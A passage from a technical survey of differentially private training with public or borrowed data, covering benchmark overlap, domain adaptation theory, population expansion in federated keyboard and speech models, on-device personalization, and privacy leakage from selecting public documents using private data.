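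Wang and colleagues have some evidence for this pattern. They scored public documents with a privately trained model, either alone or together with a large public model, and trained on the top scorers. At ε = 1.77, including the public model raised final accuracy by 0.24 percentage points for one kind of network and 0.47 for another. At ε = 18.71, it raised accuracy by 0.07 points for the first and lowered it by 0.35 for the second. These effects are in the predicted direction but small.

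The derivation depends on assumptions that real training breaks. Clipping and stopping before convergence both bias the private estimate. A private model that started from public pretraining is biased towards the public model, so the two errors point in similar directions, the cross term is positive, and averaging gains less. The formula also needs a value for d², and measuring the distance to private data uses some of the privacy budget. In addition, people don't usually average two finished estimates. Pretraining followed by private fine-tuning starts at the public estimate and moves part of the way towards the private one, so β corresponds only loosely to how far fine-tuning moves the model.

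A single d² is also too crude, because a public source may be close to the private data in some respects and distant in others. Suppose d² and σ² are both 4, with grammar accounting for only 0.1 of d² and specialist usage for the other 3.9, and the noise split evenly between them. Using one weight for both gives an error of 2, as before. Choosing the best weight for each gives an error of about 0.1 for grammar and 1.3 for specialist usage, or 1.4 in total. Good fine-tuning does something similar, keeping most of the grammar learned from the public text and using the private signal for the rest.

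### Do the benchmarks overlap with the public data?

If d² is close to zero, public data will look excellent whatever the method. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, object that much of the evidence for public pretraining comes from such cases. In their best-known example, researchers often pretrain on ImageNet, a collection of labeled web photographs, and then fine-tune privately on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes that all appear in ImageNet. CLIP, a model that learns from web images and their captions, gets 96.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with no training on it, against roughly 99% for the best models. A developer could therefore guarantee perfect privacy (ε = 0) on that benchmark by never using the private data, and lose about three percentage points of accuracy.

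Removing duplicates does not answer the objection, because two datasets can be disjoint and still come from the same distribution. Several teams pretrained on JFT, Google's unreleased collection of billions of web images, and treated ImageNet as the private data, although ImageNet was easier to obtain. They removed near-duplicates, but the two datasets still contained the same kind of images.

Differences in public data also make private training methods hard to compare. Researchers have reported private results on CIFAR-10 using public data ranging from all of ImageNet to a single specially designed image, so a better score may come from a better public model rather than better private learning.

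The objection also applies to text. Tramèr and colleagues point out that researchers usually pretrain language models on web text and then fine-tune them on other web text, as in the GPT-2 experiments with restaurant descriptions and Wikipedia tables. Medical notes or private messages may be much further from web text.

They describe two possible worlds. In "Transfermania", public data represents most sensitive tasks well, and a little fine-tuning is enough. In "Privacyland", it does not, and public pretraining may be of little use. To find out which is closer to the truth, they ask researchers to test on data that resembles real private data, such as hospital records, emails and film ratings. In a 2024 AIhub interview, *Considerations for differentially private learning with large-scale public pretraining*, Kamath still regarded the question as open.

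The paper's later version mentions one encouraging result. A team that pretrained a model on web images and privately fine-tuned it on medical images, including chest X-rays, came reasonably close to the best non-private accuracy. The team did not train a private model from scratch for comparison, so it is unclear how much the public data helped.

### Evidence from distant image tasks

Thaker, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Benefits of Public Representations for Private Transfer Learning*, ran the missing comparison on tasks that CLIP handles badly. They measured CLIP's accuracy with no training on the task (zero-shot), then trained with and without privacy. The table gives the non-private results. "Linear probe" means they froze the pretrained model and trained only a final layer on top.

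| Task | Guessing | Zero-shot CLIP | Trained from scratch | Linear probe on CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in lymph-node tissue (PCam, 2 classes) | 50% | 51.2% | 78.2% | 83.5% |
| Satellite images (fMoW, 62 classes) | 1.6% | 1.64% | 19.7% | 42.1% |
| Satellite scenes (RESISC45, 45 classes) | 2.2% | 56.3% | 41.9% | 91.7% |

Zero-shot CLIP was no better than guessing on the first two tasks, but its internal features were still useful. With privacy budgets from ε = 0.3 to ε = 5, privately fine-tuning the pretrained model beat privately training from scratch on all three tasks, by up to 67%. At small ε, training from scratch reached only about 10% on the two satellite tasks. The linear probe did better than privately fine-tuning the whole model, probably because it trains far fewer parameters and so less noise is added.

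This is good evidence that public pretraining can be useful despite poor zero-shot accuracy, but the evidence is uneven. The gain was at most about 4% on PCam, the only medical task and the closest to the data that worries Tramèr and colleagues. RESISC45 is not a very distant task, since zero-shot CLIP outperformed a network trained on it from scratch without privacy. The experiments also used batches of 32, and small batches are a poor choice under DP. Larger batches might have narrowed the gap by helping the models trained from scratch.

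Thaker and colleagues explain the result with a linear model. Each input x has p features, and the answer for task j is

y = x · (Bαⱼ) + noise.

B is a p × k matrix, with k much smaller than p. Its columns give k directions that matter for every task, public or private. The vector αⱼ specifies how task j combines those directions, and it may be completely different for the private task. We can therefore learn B from public data, but not the private α. In terms of the previous subsections, the public and private data share features but can differ in how those features relate to the output.

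The algorithm has two stages:

1. Estimate the k shared directions from n₁ public examples drawn from a varied set of tasks. Let γ measure the error, as the sine of the largest angle between the estimated directions and the true ones. It shrinks roughly as √(pk²/n₁).
2. Reduce each private example to its k coordinates along the estimated directions, and run private regression on those.

Leaving out constants and logarithms, the final error with n private examples is

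k/n + k²/(n²ε²) + γ².

The error of private regression without public data has the same first two terms, with p in place of k. For p = 1,000, k = 10, n = 2,000 and ε = 0.5, the error without public data is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, mostly from privacy noise. With public data, the first two terms add up to about 0.005. Reducing γ² to 0.01 takes about ten million public examples and brings the total error to about 0.015, a hundred times smaller than without public data.

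The condition is that the private task lies within the k directions that the public tasks reveal. Thaker and colleagues also prove a lower bound for every private algorithm that searches only within the publicly estimated directions, and its γ² term remains however many private examples there are. If a hospital's notes depend on a distinction that no public task needed, a frozen public model will not capture it, however many patients' notes are added. Full fine-tuning could in principle learn the distinction, but it adds noise to far more coordinates.

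The team checked the assumption's plausibility by examining CLIP's features for the tissue images. Most of their variation lay in a few directions, and a linear probe on them worked well. This supports a low-dimensional structure for this task, but a developer cannot use this result to know in advance whether another private task shares the same directions. The team also acknowledges that a linear model greatly simplifies a neural network.

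### Tests on medical, legal and non-English text

All three of those tasks involve images. Some tests use specialist text, but few of them include the comparisons needed to separate the effect of mismatch from the effect of noise.

Dufour and Duncan (2025), in *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2, an open model pretrained by Meta, on 44,778 hospital discharge summaries from the MIMIC-III collection to assign diagnostic codes from a list of the 50 most common. They measured performance with micro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and wrong codes. The one-billion-parameter version scored 0.52 when fine-tuned without privacy. With private fine-tuning, it scored 0.26 at ε = 2 and 0.30 at ε = 6. The best private result, 0.33 at ε = 6, came from privately training two larger models and then using them to teach the small one.

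A general-purpose model lost more than a third of its score on clinical notes under a fairly loose privacy budget. Mismatch may be part of the reason, but the experiment does not show how much the pretraining contributed, because Dufour and Duncan did not report scores for Llama before fine-tuning or for a model trained privately from scratch. They also cut the notes to 512 tokens, which would lower every score.

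Yin and Habernal continued pretraining BERT with differential privacy on 14 gigabytes of legal documents. They then fine-tuned it without privacy on two public tasks: recognising sentences that overrule an earlier decision, and choosing which of five statements matches a court's ruling. Under specific training settings, the private legal pretraining improved the results, so general text had not already taught BERT everything useful. Earlier non-private work had mostly found small gains from extra legal pretraining, which suggests that the mismatch between general and legal text was not very large. The legal documents were public, so the overlap objection applies to this study too.

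Evidence on languages with little web text is even thinner. The German Wikipedia test by Marek and colleagues is a partial substitute, but German has plenty of web text and the test had no privately trained German model for comparison. The test did suggest that fine-tuning data may leak less when it differs from the pretraining data. At ε = 8, their attacks on the fine-tuned models scored 0.78 on average for the English chats, the same as for text that matched the pretraining collection, and 0.67 for German. The lower leakage they report for unfamiliar data at that budget therefore came entirely from the German text.

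One language result from the previous section, GPT-J's failure to learn about recent AI products under DP, looks like Privacyland.

### What the theory of domain adaptation adds

The averaging formula requires knowing the distance d². Domain adaptation, the study of learning from one distribution to predict on another, provides ways to measure this distance and act on it.

Bassily, Mohri and Suresh (2022), in *Private Domain Adaptation from a Public Source*, consider a developer who has labeled public examples and unlabeled private ones. For example, the developer may want to sort users' messages by topic when nobody has labeled those messages. They measure the distance between the two datasets by discrepancy, which is the largest gap, over all pairs of predictors in the allowed class, between a pair's average squared disagreement on the public data and on the private data. If the discrepancy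 is small, two predictors that nearly agree on the public inputs also nearly agree on the private ones. Unlike many measures of distance, discrepancy ignores differences between the datasets that no allowed predictor could react to.

The method gives each public example i a weight qᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1. A standard bound then says that the expected error on the private distribution is at most the sum of

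- the weighted error on the public examples,
- the discrepancy between the weighted public inputs and the private inputs,
- a term η for conflict between the labels in the two datasets,
- terms that shrink as 1/√n with the number n of private examples.

The algorithm looks for weights that make the discrepancy small, adding noise because this step uses the private inputs. It then trains on the weighted public examples, which causes no further privacy loss.

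The weights can correct a difference in topics but not a large η. η is zero if a single predictor fits both the public and private data, and large if the correct answers to the same inputs differ between them. Because the private examples are unlabeled, the algorithm cannot detect this conflict. Bassily and colleagues state that adaptation is not possible in general when η is large, and their guarantees assume that it is small.

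The experiment was small and used artificial data with ten features. A quarter of the 1,000 public examples came from the target distribution and the rest from another. The experiment compared the method with a model trained only on the public data and with an ideal one trained on labeled private data. Without privacy, the best algorithm matched the ideal model. With privacy, its error rose gradually as ε fell. Reweighting could help here because the public data already contained relevant examples. It cannot supply examples that the public data lacks, such as text resembling hospital notes.

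Next-word prediction is easier in one respect because private text supplies its own labels, the next words. Bassily, Cortes and Mohri (2023), in *Differentially Private Domain Adaptation with Theoretical Guarantees*, cover labeled private data, where the distance between the public and private data can also reflect conflicting labels. This distance is the largest gap, over all allowed predictors, between the average loss on the private data and the average loss on the public data. Training chooses the predictor and the example weights together. It adds the estimated distance to the loss of every public example, so public data gets less weight the further it is from the private data. Other terms in the training objective keep the weights from concentrating on a few examples.

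Estimating this distance privately requires little noise, because if no loss exceeds B, changing one of the n private examples moves the estimate by at most B/n. The algorithm uses half of its ε for the estimate and adds noise of scale 2B/(εn), which is 0.0001 when B = 1, n = 10,000 and ε = 2.

Private training adds much more error than measuring the distance. With the weights fixed, privacy adds an error of at least about √(p log(1/δ))/(εn) for a model with p parameters. For a million parameters and δ = 10⁻⁶, this comes to about 0.19, leaving out constants. A developer can therefore check the distance before deciding how to train, with little additional error. For language models, the difficulty is computational. Finding the predictor with the largest gap is feasible for linear predictors but not for a neural network, and the worst case over all settings of a network is likely to be far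 too pessimistic. Restricting the search to predictors that training might plausibly produce gives a more useful number.

### Baselines that reveal harmful mismatch

Without a computable distance, developers have to detect harmful mismatch by experiment. Three simple baselines are enough to catch most of it.

The first baseline is a model trained only on the outside data. It needs no privacy budget. If it does nearly as well as the full method, the private data is adding little, either because the task overlaps with the public data or because the noise has obscured the private signal. On Stack Overflow, the private rounds improved on the news-trained model by about ten points.

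Comparing the combined method with a model trained only on the private data, under the same privacy budget, shows whether the outside data helps. On Stack Overflow at ε = 1.77, the private-only model scored about seven points lower. If the combined method scores lower than the private-only model, the outside data is doing harm, which researchers call negative transfer. The comparison is fair only if the private-only model is tuned as carefully, including with large batches, and the developer discloses anything that model takes from public models, such as a tokenizer.

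Unweighted pooling, which mixes all the examples and treats them alike, is a baseline for judging whether a more elaborate way of combining the data is worthwhile. It weights each dataset by its size and ignores how far apart the datasets are. With a million public examples and 10,000 private ones, the private data gets a weight of about 1%. In the averaging formula with d² = 4 and σ² = 1, the error is then 3.9, hardly better than with public data alone, while the best weight gives 0.8.

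Kovačević, Cyffers and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics and Dataset Selection for Private Transfer Learning*, analyse a regression method that gives each outside source its own correction, so that the source's relationship between inputs and answers can differ from the target's. A penalty controls the size of the correction. With no penalty, the source has no influence on the target model. With an infinite penalty, the correction is zero and the method becomes weighted pooling, which ignores any difference in answers. Their formula predicts the error from summary statistics such as sample sizes, feature correlations and the noise level, so a developer can estimate in advance whether a source is worth using. They tested its predictions on three real datasets. In their setting, privacy noise protects the outside data and the target's own data is used without noise, which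 is the reverse of public pretraining. Both the noise and the mismatch make a source less useful, and a source with a large sample can still make the target model worse.

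## Borrowing users' data from another application

The most useful outside text is sometimes private too. For a Swahili voice assistant, it may be the messages that people type in Swahili. Training on these messages uses privacy budget, just as training on dictated speech does, but it adds people to a small training population. Koga and colleagues call this population expansion. The messages are the source, the dictated speech is the target, and the model only needs to do well on the target.

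Borrowing users' data from another application has three expected benefits. The server spends less time waiting for a full cohort. Each cohort is a smaller fraction of the population, so the server can add less noise for the same ε if the sampling is truly random. The model also trains on more people's writing, which reduces sampling error, the chance difference between the people who took part in training and everyone the model will serve.

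### How long the server waits

The upper bound on the expected wait, which is proportional to C/(N − C), comes from a simple model. Of N phones, a fraction p is ready to train at any moment. The server samples each phone with probability q, so Npq phones join at once. If the round needs a cohort of C phones, the server must wait for k = C − Npq more from the m = N(1 − p) phones that are not ready.

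Suppose each of those m phones becomes ready and joins after a random time that averages 1/λ and follows an exponential distribution. With m phones pending, the first arrives after 1/(mλ) on average. Then m − 1 phones are pending, so the next takes 1/((m − 1)λ), and so on. The expected wait is

(1/λ) · [1/m + 1/(m − 1) + … + 1/(m − k + 1)].

This sum lies between (1/λ) · k/(m + 1) and the upper limit (1/λ) · C/(N − C).

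Suppose 5% of phones are ready, q equals C/N, and the other phones take a day on average to join. With 100,000 people and cohorts of 5,000, 250 phones join immediately and the server waits for 4,750 of the 95,000 that weren't ready. The wait is about 74 minutes a round, or more than three months over 2,000 rounds. With a million people and the same cohort size, it is about 7 minutes a round, or 10 days in total.

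Real phones are less independent than the model assumes. Many charge overnight, so they become available, and later unavailable, at about the same time. Koga and colleagues calculated the waiting times from the model and did not measure any on devices.

### Weighting the borrowed text

Unweighted pooling of the two groups would get the shorter wait, but the larger source would dominate the training.

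Instance weighting corrects this by multiplying the loss on each piece of text by a weight. Let p_T(x) be the probability of text x in the target and p_S(x) its probability in the source. With the weight p_T(x)/p_S(x), the average loss on source text becomes the average loss on target text:

Σ p_S(x) · [p_T(x)/p_S(x)] · L(x) = Σ p_T(x) · L(x).

The two probabilities are hard to estimate. Koga and colleagues cut all text into ten-word sequences and multiplied the frequencies of the individual words, which compounds small differences. If each of the ten words is twice as common in the target, the ratio is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and if each is half as common, it is 1/1,024. A few extreme sequences could determine the whole update.

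They therefore used a relative weight, an idea from Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011), in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*. For source text, with α as the target's share of the population, it is

w(x) = p_T(x) / (α · p_T(x) + (1 − α) · p_S(x)).

Text from target users always has weight 1. For source text, dividing the numerator and denominator of the weight by p_S(x) gives w = r/(αr + 1 − α), where r = p_T(x)/p_S(x), so the weight depends only on α and r. At α = 0.1, source text five times more likely in the target gets a weight of 5/(0.5 + 0.9) = 3.57, and text five times less likely gets 0.2/(0.02 + 0.9) = 0.22.

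| How much likelier the text is in the target | Ordinary weight | Relative weight (α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 times | 1,024 | 9.91 |
| 5 times | 5 | 3.57 |
| equally likely | 1 | 1 |
| 5 times less likely | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| 1,024 times less likely | 0.001 | 0.001 |

No weight can exceed 1/α = 10, because the denominator is always at least α · p_T(x).

The cap makes the objective somewhat less accurate. Across the whole pool, text that is five times more likely in the target than in the other application counts for about three quarters as much as it would in training on the target alone. Text that is 1,024 times more likely counts for about 11% as much. The weighted objective therefore still overweights text that the two applications have in common, and the most distinctive target text has to come from the target users.

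Clipping further limits the effect of the weights, because each phone applies them to its own loss before clipping its update. If the update already exceeds the clipping norm, a larger weight cannot increase that person's influence. The weights can still change how much each of a person's sequences contributes to the update, and they can shrink the updates of people whose text is unrelated to the target.

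### Why the word frequencies need their own budget

The word frequencies come from private text, but every phone needs the table to calculate its weights, so the table is in effect public. If the table were exact and the count for a rare surname rose from zero to one when a certain person joined, the table would reveal that this person had typed the surname.

Koga and colleagues used ε = 0.8 for the frequency tables and ε = 1.2, with all of δ, for training the model, which gives a total of ε = 2 by sequential composition. Each person contributed at most five sequences of ten words to the tables, and so could change the counts by at most 50 in total. They protected the counts with the geometric mechanism, which adds a random whole number to each. For a sensitivity of 50 and ε = 0.8, the standard calibration gives noise with a standard deviation of about 88.

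The noise is harmless for common words. In the speech experiment, the training group had about 41,000 target users, who together could supply at most 2 million words. A word that makes up 1% of the text would appear about 20,000 times, so noise of 88 hardly matters. A word that appears once in 20,000 words would have a count of about 100, which is close to the size of the noise. Names and topical terms are often that rare, and they also tend to distinguish one application from another.

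The vocabulary did not have this protection. Koga and colleagues built it from the 10,000 most frequent words in the target users' training text and assumed this list was known in advance. Strictly speaking, this leaves the same kind of gap in the privacy guarantee as the legal tokenizer that Yin and Habernal built from their private documents. A real deployment would need a public word list or a differentially private method for finding one.

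### Pretraining on the source, fine-tuning on the target

The second method applies the two-stage recipe to private data. The server first trains with DP on source users in cohorts of 5,000, then fine-tunes with DP on target users in cohorts of 500. Shrinking the cohort in proportion to the population keeps the wait the same, since 500/(100,000 − 500) equals 5,000/(1,000,000 − 5,000). If nobody belongs to both groups, each stage can use the full ε = 2.

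Plain pretraining on the source gives every message equal weight. The third method, weighted pretraining, uses the relative weights in the first stage, so messages that resemble the target influence the model most. Researchers without privacy constraints often get a similar effect by pretraining on more text from the target domain, but here there isn't enough such text. Because this method needs the frequency tables, each training stage runs at ε = 1.2.

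### What the experiments found

Koga and colleagues tested the methods on two pairs of datasets. In the first, SubReddits, the target was comments from three Reddit forums on news and politics, and the source was comments from five forums on stocks. Of the 117,708 people in this pair, about 12% had written in both groups of forums. In the second pair, the target was Common Voice transcripts from 68,312 speakers, and the source was Reddit comments from enough randomly chosen users to make the whole population ten times the number of speakers. Common Voice volunteers mostly read prepared sentences aloud, so the transcripts are a rough substitute for what people say to an assistant.

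The model was a small LSTM like the one McMahan and colleagues used. Every method ran for 2,000 rounds at ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁶, and the two-stage methods used 1,000 rounds for each stage. The table gives perplexity on text from target users who were not in the training group.

| Training | SubReddits | Common Voice |
|---|---|---|
| Target only, cohorts of 500 | 414.61 | 320.13 |
| Target only, cohorts of 5,000 | 358.06 | 241.42 |
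| Unweighted pooling | 400.90 | 302.64 |
| Pooling, shared and domain-specific representations | 380.79 | 233.43 |
| Pooling, domain-specific layers (DEMix) | 396.68 | 255.87 |
| Instance weighting | 356.37 | 234.22 |
| Source, then target | 370.24 | 217.62 |
| Weighted source, then target | 347.78 | 203.14 |

Unweighted pooling did worse than training on the target data alone with the same cohort size, even though the larger population allowed less noise, so the borrowed text was hurting performance. Weighted pretraining had the lowest perplexity on both tasks, 13% below pooling on SubReddits and 33% below it on Common Voice.

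Pooling is a weak baseline, however. Against target-only training at the full cohort of 5,000, the gains shrink to about 3% and 16%, so borrowing would add little on SubReddits for a developer who has time to gather cohorts that large. For one who doesn't, the relevant comparison is with cohorts of 500, which take about as long to gather, and weighted pretraining is 16% and 37% better than those.

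On SubReddits, plain pretraining on the stock forums gave a worse model than target-only training at the full cohort, while pretraining with instance weights gave a slightly better one. On Common Voice, plain pretraining easily beat instance weighting. One possible reason is that a fair number of stock forum comments read like news discussion, and the weights can pick these out, while few Reddit comments resemble sentences from Common Voice. With few similar comments to pick out, the training rounds on real transcripts would matter more. Architectures with separate parts for each domain also helped on Common Voice, but they make the model larger, so each phone has to send more data.

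The study reports one number for each method and no measure of variation across repeated runs, which leaves the 3% gain in doubt. Like McMahan and colleagues, the team also simulated the large cohorts by training with 400 users a round and scaling the noise as if there were 5,000. This simulation cannot measure how much a larger cohort reduces sampling error.

The weights are crude because multiplying word frequencies ignores word order. A high weight means only that the words are common in the target, so a zookeeper's messages about pythons could get a high weight for a programmers' assistant.

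The small LSTM is a fairly minor limitation for phones, since Google's keyboard model was also a one-layer LSTM, with about 6 million parameters, according to *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications* (2024). A more serious limitation is that no run in the experiment started from a publicly pretrained model. On Stack Overflow, pretraining on public news text raised accuracy by about seven percentage points at a similar ε. Private messages might still help after such pretraining, since they are closer to speech than news is, but the experiment does not show how much.

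### Other ways around a small population

Developers now have other ways to shorten the wait. In asynchronous federated learning, the server adds updates as they arrive instead of waiting for a full cohort each round. Some of those updates start from an older version of the model, which interferes with momentum, a standard technique that carries part of each past update into the next. *Momentum Approximation in Asynchronous Private Federated Learning* (Yu, Song et al., 2024), a study that involved two of the Apple researchers behind population expansion, approximates the correct momentum with a weighted average of past updates. Training converged 1.15 to 4 times faster with this method than with a naive combination of asynchronous training and momentum.

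Google has gone further and moved the training off the phones. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each phone encrypts its training text and uploads it once. Only published programs can decrypt the text, and only inside sealed server hardware designed to keep out even the operator. The server then has all the text available and doesn't have to wait for a cohort of phones.

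Google's older system took 38 days to train a Japanese keyboard model for 3,000 rounds with cohorts of 6,500. In that time, 35.5 million phones were available at some point, but only 8.5 million contributed. Another 20.5 million never received any work, and 6.5 million received some but could not finish it. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all.

It also lets the server space out each person's contributions as widely as possible, which reduces the privacy loss. An English model trained this way needed a privacy budget a third the size of its predecessor's and took three weeks to train instead of two months. In a live test, users typed about as fast and corrected suggestions about as often as before.

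Such a system removes most of the reason to borrow users to save time. It does not help with languages in which few people dictate. Most of the available Japanese phones that did not upload had no suitable text, and a lack of text would be the main obstacle for a Swahili assistant. The noise problem also remains, because the privacy loss still depends on how many people contribute data. Borrowing would still add people, and it should be easier to organise when the text is already on a server. Sealed hardware has known security weaknesses, and Google has used the system only for models of up to 10 million parameters.

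Public speech is another substitute. Pelikan, Azam and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Differentially Private Federated Learning for Speech Recognition*, trained a recogniser with about 250 million parameters without privacy on 100 hours of audiobooks. They then fine-tuned it with private federated learning on Common Voice English, treating each of its 34,753 speakers as a user. The audiobook model alone got 61.2% of the words in the test recordings wrong. Fine-tuning with noise reduced this to 21.2%, close to the 19.1% reached without noise.

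The privacy guarantee for that result is hypothetical. With the real number of speakers, ε was about 100 million, which gives no meaningful protection. The stated ε = 7.2 holds if 70 million people take part, in cohorts of about 200,000, and training works equally well at that scale. With 7 million people and more noise, ε is 4.5 and the error rises to 23.7%. Pelikan and colleagues consider 7 million users realistic for less widely spoken languages, but that seems optimistic for a voice assistant in many of those languages.

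They also compared starting models in runs without DP. A model trained on 960 hours of out-of-domain audiobooks gave better final results than one trained on much less audio, recorded by a tenth of the Common Voice speakers. The amount of source data can therefore matter more than its closeness to the target, at least when there is plenty of target data for fine-tuning.

### When a private source is worth borrowing

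Theory gives a rule for simpler problems. Li, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Transfer Learning with Differential Privacy*, studied several sites, such as hospitals, that each add noise before sending anything out. One of the problems is to estimate an average at a target site with n₀ records, with help from source sites whose true averages differ from it by at most h. Apart from constants, the best achievable error is the smaller of

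- 1/√n₀ + 1/(n₀ε), from using the target alone,
- h + 1/√(Σ min(n, n²ε²)), from pooling, where the sum covers the target and every similar source and n is each site's number of records.

With 1,000 target records and one source of 90,000 records, at ε = 0.1, the target alone gives an error of about 0.042 and pooling gives h + 0.003, so borrowing helps if h is below about 0.038. At ε = 0.01, the target-only error rises to 0.13 while the pooled term barely changes, so the source can be more than three times as far away and still help. This agrees with the averaging formula of the previous section, in which tighter privacy makes distant data more valuable. Li, Tian and colleagues also give a way to identify similar sources without knowing h in advance.

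Kovačević and colleagues give a rule for weighting each source when each adds its own privacy noise to its data. In their regression setting, the best weight is the variance of the ordinary noise in the target's answers divided by the total noise variance in the source's answers, including the privacy noise. If the two start equally noisy and the source then adds privacy noise with four times that variance, its weight is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. In tests on law-school grades and Beijing house prices, adding sources one at a time according to their predicted effect on the target error worked better than adding them at random or largest first. But in population expansion, the server adds noise once to the sum of all updates, so the weights need to reflect only how closely the text resembles the target.

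Most developers can choose something between training a separate model and pooling all the data. *On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2022) studies organisations that each protect their own records. Each organisation trains its own model, with a penalty for moving away from the average of all the models. They train independently if there is no penalty and share one model if it is very large. As the privacy requirement became stricter, the organisations gained from keeping their models closer together, because averaging cancelled more of the noise.

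### Keeping part of the model on the phone

Another response to mismatch is to let each user keep a personal part of the model. The server trains a shared part with DP and publishes it. Each phone then combines the shared part with its own text to produce the personal part, which never leaves the phone. Theorists call this the billboard model, as if the server posted its noisy results for everyone to read. This setup satisfies joint differential privacy, which *Personalization Improves Privacy-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Federated Learning* (2022) defines by what everyone except the user can see. The personal part needs no noise because only the user can see it.

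An early version came from Peterson, Kanani and Marathe (2019), in *Private Federated Learning with Domain Adaptation*. Each user has a shared model trained with noise, a personal model trained without it, and a small gate a(x) between 0 and 1 that depends on the input:

prediction = a(x) · shared(x) + (1 − a(x)) · personal(x).

The gate learns which inputs the shared model handles well, so the personal model only has to learn the rest. A test of this method on spam filtering had 15 users, each with 50 labeled emails for training. Users who trained alone averaged 81.2% accuracy.

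| Noise on the shared model | Shared model only | Shared and personal, mixed |
|---|---|---|
| none | 90.8% | 92.1% |
| low | 79.3% | 92.2% |
| high | 76.9% | 91.3% |

With noise, the shared model was less accurate than what users achieved on their own, so taking part would have hurt them. The mixture lost almost no accuracy. The experiment had only fifteen users, accuracy varied widely between them, and Peterson and colleagues report noise levels without an ε, so the result demonstrates the mechanism but is little evidence of how it would perform under a real privacy budget.

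Snedeker, Zhou and Bassily (2025), in *Private Model Personalization Revisited*, prove what such a split can achieve for linear regression. As in the model of Thaker and colleagues, k shared directions matter to everyone, and each user combines them differently. Here the server learns the directions from private data:

1. The server sends the current directions to all phones.
2. Each phone finds the combination that best fits one batch of its own examples.
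3. Using a second batch, it calculates how the directions should change, clips this gradient and sends it.
4. The server averages the gradients, adds noise and updates the directions.

At the end, each phone fits its combination once more on examples it had set aside. Using separate batches in steps 2 and 3 keeps the gradients smaller, so the server can add less noise. The error has a privacy term that shrinks with the square of the number of users, and a term k/m, where m is the number of examples per user. With k = 10 and 100 examples per user, the second term is 0.1 however many other people join. Borrowed users can therefore improve the shared part, but they don't reduce the error caused by a person having dictated very little.

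Similar designs now exist for large language models. *FLEx* (2025) uses a mixture of experts, a model that contains many specialised blocks and uses a few of them for each word. Each participant fine-tunes one block on its own data, keeps that block, and sends back only changes to the shared parts. Keeping the block local does not give a DP guarantee, since the shared changes still need clipping and noise. *FedMentor* (2025) does add noise as it fine-tunes a language model with LoRA across three collections of mental-health text. It gives each domain its own privacy budget, so the more sensitive material can get stronger protection. It aims for one model that works across all three domains, whereas success in population expansion is measured on the target alone.

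## Picking public documents that resemble the private text

Public text is so plentiful that a developer can pretrain only on the documents closest to the private text. In principle, small models have the most to gain from this. In *Selective Pre-training for Private Fine-tuning*, Yu, Gopi and colleagues (2023) used OpenWebText, a collection of about four billion tokens from web pages. A model with 21 million parameters did as well after pretraining on a random 15% of the collection as after pretraining on all of it, so any further improvement had to come from better-chosen text.

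To know which public documents resemble the private text, however, something has to read the private text.

### Selection can leak private data

Using private data to choose public documents can leak the private data, even if the developer trains only on the public documents. *Curation Leaks* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) showed this with images. In the most vulnerable selection method, each of 12.8 million public images is scored by its similarity to the nearest private image, and the developer keeps the top scorers. Each score depends on one private image, so an attacker who sees the scores and has a list of candidate private images can work out which candidate produced each score. The list of chosen images alone was enough to identify every private image that was the nearest neighbour of some public one.

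The finished model also leaked, though the attacker had to plant data in advance. The researchers planted public images with irrelevant captions, such as "ratatouille", choosing each image so that the selection would tend to pick it only if one particular private image was present. A model trained on a planted image then gives its caption too much probability. With 100 private satellite images, the attack identified up to 21.4% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the images that were not in the set. This figure assumes the attacker can tell without error which planted images the model was trained on, because the researchers checked only once that a trained model picks up such captions and after that just counted the planted images that were selected.

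Adding noise to the selection prevents most of this leakage. In a test with 1,000 private images, the detection rate at the same 1% false-alarm rate was 98.4% without protection, 5.4% with DP selection at ε = 100, and 1.1% at ε = 10, which is about the rate for random guessing.

In the federated method *FLoKD* (2026), each device compares public samples with the token frequencies in its own text and uploads only the indices of the samples that match best. These indices need noise like any other output computed from private text, even though the upload is small.

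Sha and colleagues let each private example cast one vote for the nearest of a set of candidate texts, then add noise to the totals. Votes are easier to protect because one example can change only one total, and only by one. Their candidates are synthetic, and the method would probably not carry over to a web corpus. With millions of documents and a few tens of thousands of votes, most documents would get no votes and the noise would determine the ranking.

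### Selective pretraining: a private classifier ranks the corpus

Yu and colleagues replace the votes with a classifier, which can score documents that aren't especially close to any private example. Their method takes a private dataset, a public corpus, a privacy budget and a limit on the size of the final model, and produces a small model trained with DP.

1. Label every private passage "private". Draw five times as many random passages from the public corpus and label them "public".
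2. Fine-tune a pretrained language model with DP to tell the two apart.
3. Run this classifier over the whole public corpus and sort the passages by its confidence that they are private.
4. Keep passages from the top of the list until there are enough tokens.
5. Pretrain the small model from scratch on this slice, without noise.
6. Fine-tune it on the private data with DP.

Only steps 2 and 6 use the private data, so they share the budget. The rest is post-processing.

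Let r be a passage's probability in the private text divided by its probability in the public corpus. With five public examples for every private one, an ideal classifier gives the passage a probability of r/(r + 5) of being private, which is 0.17 when r = 1 and 0.5 when r = 5. This probability rises with r, so sorting passages by it ranks them by r. Koga and colleagues estimated the same ratio for their instance weights by multiplying word frequencies, but a classifier can also use word order and format. Yu and colleagues also tried versions in which a passage's chance of selection grew with its score, and found no statistical difference from taking the highest-scoring passages.

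The classifier uses little of the privacy budget. In the main experiment, its ε was 0.7 on its own, out of a total of 7.3. Under tight accounting, the ε values of separate steps do not simply add up, so making room for the classifier meant raising the noise multiplier in the final fine-tuning only from 1.00 to 1.03. The extra public examples also reduce the classifier's privacy loss, because for a given batch size they make each private passage six times less likely to enter a batch. The task is also easy, since the classifier starts from a pretrained model and has to learn only one yes-or-no distinction.

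The classifier's F1 score, which penalises both missed private passages and false alarms, was 98.5%, compared with 92.7% for one that started from random parameters. Training took about an hour on one GPU, and scoring all of OpenWebText took less than two hours on eight.

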